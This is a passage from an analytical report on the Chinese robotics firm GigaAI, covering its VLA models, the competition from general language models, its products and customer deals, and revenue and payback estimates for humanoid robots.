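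Adding a language model does not always help, however. Berman and colleagues let language models supervise a VLA and reject actions that looked wrong. Overall, the combination did worse than the VLA alone because the supervisors also interfered with good actions. The newest models they tested reduced performance much less than older ones, and the strongest improved results on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. These results suggest that a planner is useful for difficult tasks but gets in the way on routine ones.

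GigaBrain-0.7 already divides the work this way, and its planner could be the first part that general-purpose models replace. The part that turns a step into fast, precise movement would be harder to replace, and GigaAI has put most of its robot data there.

General-purpose models can also misunderstand their surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on the same everyday situations in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often models would fail in ordinary use, but they show that a model's sensible answer in text is poor evidence that it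 will control a robot sensibly. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT models have beaten the best VLAs at handling objects.

### Huang's reply

Huang responded to the language-model companies in a WeChat post, which JRJ quotes alongside the December results. He wrote that their entry into robotics had ended the dispute over general and specialist models, because general models were now the only path. He added that language and code models work for robots but are far from enough, and that GigaAI would soon publish its own results using them.

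These statements are consistent if "general" means a single robot model that handles many tasks and bodies, which is how GigaAI describes GigaBrain. In that case, Huang is rejecting both robots built for one job and the idea that a chatbot can do everything. Current evidence supports him on speed and real-robot reliability, but less so on simulated tasks, where a language model appears to be well ahead of his newest policy. His plan to publish work with language models suggests that he takes the competition seriously.

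He added that GigaAI's results on real robots had recently begun to feel qualitatively different, and predicted a breakthrough in general robot models within one or two years. In October, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicted one within one to three years. Both men run companies that would gain from a breakthrough, and such forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a financial analyst's forecast, which TIME printed in 1983, that personal robots would find their real market in about a decade.

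## What GigaAI sells and to whom

GigaAI sells robots, devices that record training data, driving-simulation software, and engineering services that adapt its models to a customer's site. Coverage of its launches and deals does not include prices.

GigaAI's main industrial robot is the Maker H01, which it unveiled in November 2025. A two-legged model, the Maker L01, followed on 21 August 2026. 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026) describes a 42 kg machine with 31 joint motors and a swappable battery. It can run at 4 metres a second and do somersaults. GigaAI offers it for research and robot competitions, so it probably won't do much factory work. Unlike GigaAI, Unitree published a price for the robot arm it launched the same day, starting at 9,900 yuan.

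GigaAI's home robot is the SeeLight S1, and Dou reports that the company planned a successor, the S2, for the third quarter. The S1 may be nearly the same machine as the Maker H01. Stuff's *Chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026) found only the H01 on the company's website and said the two look extremely similar.

GigaAI offers DriveDreamer and a later version, DriveDreamer4D, for cars. Gasgoo's *With 1 billion yuan invested* says both are in large-scale industrial use. It names the carmaker Li Auto and the car-technology supplier ECARX as partners but does not say what either pays.

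### From interest to income

Company announcements use "deploy" for both trials and sales. Six steps separate a customer's interest from the seller's income:

1. In a partnership, two companies agree to work together, and neither has to buy anything.
2. In a pilot, a customer tries a few robots on its own site, sometimes without paying.
3. A framework agreement sets a rough quantity and period but leaves the purchases to later orders.
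4. A firm order commits the buyer to pay a stated price for stated goods.
5. At delivery, the goods reach the customer.
6. The seller recognises revenue, meaning that it enters the sale in its accounts, once the customer has control of the goods. For machinery this often means after installation and acceptance.

Shanghai University's purchase contract for a robot platform is a firm order. It fixes the price at 2.36 million yuan, requires delivery within 60 days, and counts the equipment as delivered only when it is working and the university has accepted it. By contrast, the deal Greg describes in *EngineAI, Duolun Technology join forces to deploy over 2,000 humanoid robots* is a framework agreement. Duolun, which makes driver-training systems, plans to buy the robots over three years, depending on demand and the progress of its projects.

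GigaAI's announced deals are mostly on the lower steps:

| Other party | What GigaAI provides | Furthest step with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FAW's die-making unit | Maker H01 robots | Pilot, possibly a paid one |
| Longsheng Technology | Models and Maker robots | Framework agreement, plus a first delivery of unknown size |
| Households | About 100 SeeLight S1 robots | Pilot or orders (accounts differ) |
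| Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | Maker H01 | Delivery |
| JD.com and EMS | Unknown | Unknown, though the press calls them customers |
| Li Auto and ECARX | Driving simulation | In use, on unknown terms |
| CR Mixc | Robots and training tools | Partnership, with pilots to follow |
| PaXini | Models | Technology partnership |

On 7 June, eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) reported that GigaAI had placed 100 robots in homes. Eight days later, Dou reported about 100 orders for household robots, with mass delivery to begin the next quarter. These may be the same robots, and it is unclear whether the households bought them or are testing them for the company.

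### The FAW factory

In April 2026 GigaAI announced a project with a die-making unit of the carmaker FAW, which English reports call FAW Mould or FAW Tooling Die Technology. Dies are the heavy tools that press sheet metal into car parts. Dou says the Maker H01's jobs there include unloading boxes and carrying goods between areas. Gasgoo calls the project China's first "full-process solution" for an embodied-AI robot in a real factory.

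The third partner, Alibaba Cloud, already had a three-phase AI plan with FAW that ends with embodied AI, according to a separate Gasgoo report. The coverage doesn't describe Alibaba Cloud's contribution to the robot project.

It also doesn't give the number of robots, their speed, or their error rate. Errors matter a great deal in this kind of work. For example, if a robot unloads 200 boxes an hour and handles 98% of them correctly, it needs help four times an hour. A worker looking after twelve such robots would have to deal with 48 problems an hour, or one every 75 seconds. FAW needs figures like these from its own site to decide whether to buy more robots, because GigaAI's laboratory success rates come from other tasks.

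AgiBot, a Shanghai competitor, disclosed more about a similar deal in August 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports that the car-parts supplier Fulin bought nearly 100 wheeled robots for one factory, for tens of millions of yuan. That is roughly 200,000 to 1 million yuan per robot. Fulin's order is firm and has an approximate price, whereas the FAW announcement only names the customer.

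FAW may also become a competitor. At the World Robot Conference in August, FAW Die & Technology, apparently the same unit, showed wheeled robots, two-legged humanoids and joint modules, according to Gasgoo's *WRC 2026*. The unit is building a common control platform for them. FAW could still use GigaAI's models in these machines, but it would have less need for Maker robots.

### Longsheng's 1,000 robots

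The June agreement with Longsheng Technology, a car-parts maker in Wuxi, looks much larger, at 1,000 robots over three years, but Longsheng has not agreed to buy them. According to Gasgoo's *Deployment of 1,000 Units in 3 Years, GigaAI Signs Another Major Partnership*, Longsheng's subsidiary Longsheng Weirui will manufacture the robot bodies, and the two partners "aim to facilitate" their deployment at public institutions and other companies in Wuxi.

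Longsheng is therefore mainly a supplier, and most of the buyers have yet to commit. The partners have delivered a first batch, which passed checks on industrial handling, but the article doesn't report how many robots were in it or who received them.

Longsheng's shares trade in Shenzhen, so its filings might be expected to contain any binding terms. 隆盛科技's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), its report for January to June, covers the month of the agreement, but its account of the robot business does not mention GigaAI. It says that Weirui has adopted LingBot-VLA, a free model from an Ant Group company, and is working with Bosch and the steelmaker Baosteel on factory uses. Weirui also makes its own humanoid, Lansen, which already grips motor parts in Longsheng's factories. The report describes the robot business as small, with no significant contribution to results so far.

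The report's table of major operating contracts is empty. This is limited evidence, because the table also omits a motor-parts project that the report values at about 2 billion yuan. Wuxi Longsheng Technology's *Announcement on Receiving Project Designation Letter from Customer by Wholly-Owned Subsidiary* gives that project's expected revenue, length and starting date. No similar notice about the GigaAI agreement has come to light. Listed companies don't have to announce every contract, so a modest binding order could exist. But Longsheng presents robots to its shareholders as a source of future growth, so it would have had good reason to publicise a large order.

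Public bodies in Wuxi may well be willing to try the robots. 智通財經 reports that Longsheng and Weirui signed an agreement with the city's Binhu district to build a robot innovation centre for about 350 million yuan. Xishan State Investment, which joined GigaAI's March funding round, also appears to be from Wuxi. However, public institutions can get robots without buying them, as when Weirui donated one to a school in May.

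### JD.com, EMS and "hundreds of leading clients"

周 names FAW, the online retailer JD.com and the postal courier EMS as GigaAI customers, but doesn't say what they bought, how much or when. JD.com and EMS both handle many parcels, so they may be trying robots in warehouses. JD.com could equally have bought recording devices for its project to film people at work.

The best-documented delivery went to an existing partner. Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries* reports that the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center received the first Maker H01 two months after the robot's launch. GigaAI and the centre had agreed in October 2025 to build a "data factory" for robot training. The sale may be real, but a centre that trains robots can accept lower productivity from them than a car factory can. It can use a robot that fails often, because failed attempts are also useful for training.

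Gasgoo reports that GigaAI's products serve "hundreds of leading clients" at home and abroad. The wording is nearly the same in each article, which suggests it comes from the company. Press coverage names about ten organisations, but three of them (Longsheng, Alibaba Cloud and the touch-sensor company PaXini) seem to be working with GigaAI rather than buying from it. For example, Gasgoo's *GigaAI, PaXini Form Strategic Partnership* describes joint development but no purchase.

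That leaves about seven possible customers. The claim could still be true if it includes every laboratory with a recording device and every studio that has paid for generated video, since GigaAI also sells to content creators. But "leading" would then be an overstatement, and hundreds of small accounts might bring in less revenue than one large factory. A Hong Kong prospectus normally gives the share of revenue from the five largest customers, which would be more informative than the number of clients.

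Gasgoo also lists repeat business from industrial clients among GigaAI's signs of progress in March. It cites further investment by earlier backers as evidence, but that doesn't show that customers reordered. No repeat order is public.

In March, GigaAI set a target of delivering 1,000 robots in 2026. Gasgoo's *Raised 2.5 Billion Yuan in a Month* repeats the target. The Longsheng plan runs for three years, so even an early start in Wuxi would supply only part of that number. GigaAI has not said how many robots it has delivered. Meeting the target would still leave it far behind AgiBot, which produced its 15,000th humanoid in June, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

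### Hardware, software and engineering

A yuan of software revenue is usually worth more to a company than a yuan of robot sales. The difference is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what was sold:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of sales) / revenue

Every additional robot needs motors, a battery and assembly, while another copy of a trained model costs little beyond computing and support. Seer, the "robot brain" company that listed in June, reported a gross margin of about 80% on its controllers and 46.6% overall, according to an investor feed on Webull. Longsheng's margins on its three main lines of car parts ranged from 7.6% to 24% in the first half of 2026. Robots are newer and face less price pressure than car parts, but Longsheng's figures show how thin margins can become once manufacturing matures.

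Some kinds of revenue also recur more easily than others. A customer that buys a robot may not need another for years, though it may pay for repairs. A software licence can renew every year. Engineering work recurs least easily, because staff have to visit each new site, record its tasks and adjust the model. GigaAI's agreement with CR Mixc, which manages shopping centres and other property, includes all three. According to Gasgoo's *GigaAI and CR Mixc Forge Partnership*, GigaAI will supply robots, training tools and data processing, and handle tuning and on-site delivery. If each building needs its own tuning, costs will rise almost as fast as sales. GigaAI's work on policies that learn from few demonstrations could help keep those costs down.

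### What 1,000 robots would bring in

UBTech's sales provide a rough price for a full-size humanoid. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports that the company sold 1,079 of them in 2025 for 820 million yuan, or

820 million / 1,079 ≈ 760,000 yuan each

The Maker robots may cost much less. GigaAI's share also depends on whether it sells the whole robot or only supplies the model to Longsheng Weirui. The first row below uses UBTech's average price, and the other two use invented prices.

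| What GigaAI sells | Revenue per robot | 1,000 robots | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole robot at UBTech's price | 760,000 yuan | 760 million yuan | 253 million yuan |
| Whole robot at a lower price | 300,000 yuan | 300 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Model only | 80,000 yuan | 80 million yuan | 27 million yuan |

Even the first row comes to only about $37 million a year, about one-eightieth of the $3 billion valuation. The model-only row compares better on gross profit than on revenue. At an 80% gross margin, GigaAI would make a gross profit of 64,000 yuan per robot. Selling whole robots at UBTech's price would bring in more than nine times the revenue per robot, but at a 20% margin the gross profit would be 152,000 yuan, less than two and a half times as much.

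Deliveries would probably start slowly. If GigaAI delivered 100 robots in the first year, 300 in the second and 600 in the third, revenue at UBTech's price would be 76 million, 228 million and 456 million yuan. The accounts in an early 2027 prospectus would include little of this revenue, so investors would have to trust that the rest would come.

### Are China's factories an advantage?

Huang told Bloomberg in July that China is well placed in physical uses of AI. Other Chinese robot makers attribute this partly to the country's factories. In an August report by the state broadcaster CCTV, they said they had learned to solve problems quickly from China's huge range of factories, restaurants and shops. CCTV called Chinese factories the best "gym" for industrial robots because demanding customers kept pushing manufacturers to improve. China became a net exporter of industrial robots in 2025,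 and its exports of them grew another 13.2% in the first seven months of 2026.

This is good evidence for conventional robots, which repeat precise movements in a fixed place. Factories bought many of them, and the sales paid for the improvements. GigaAI would need the same to happen with general-purpose robots. Variety also helps a young company less if every factory requires its own engineering project. The factory owner may also keep the data or, like FAW, develop its own robots.

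Pilots in many factories may not lead to orders. MERICS, a Berlin-based research institute that studies China, notes in its comment *UBTech* that UBTech's partnerships with technology giants have so far not gone beyond pilots and concept tests. UBTech said in January 2026 that its newest humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker. Some customers buy anyway, as its 1,079 sales show, but the decision is harder for a factory manager who wants to save money.

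If a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, a 760,000-yuan robot working three shifts at half a person's speed replaces one and a half workers and saves 150,000 yuan a year. It would pay for itself in about five years, before repairs and electricity, which is a long wait when a better model may appear within months. The wait would fall to two and a half years if the robot worked at a person's full speed, or to two years if it worked at half speed but cost 300,000 yuan.
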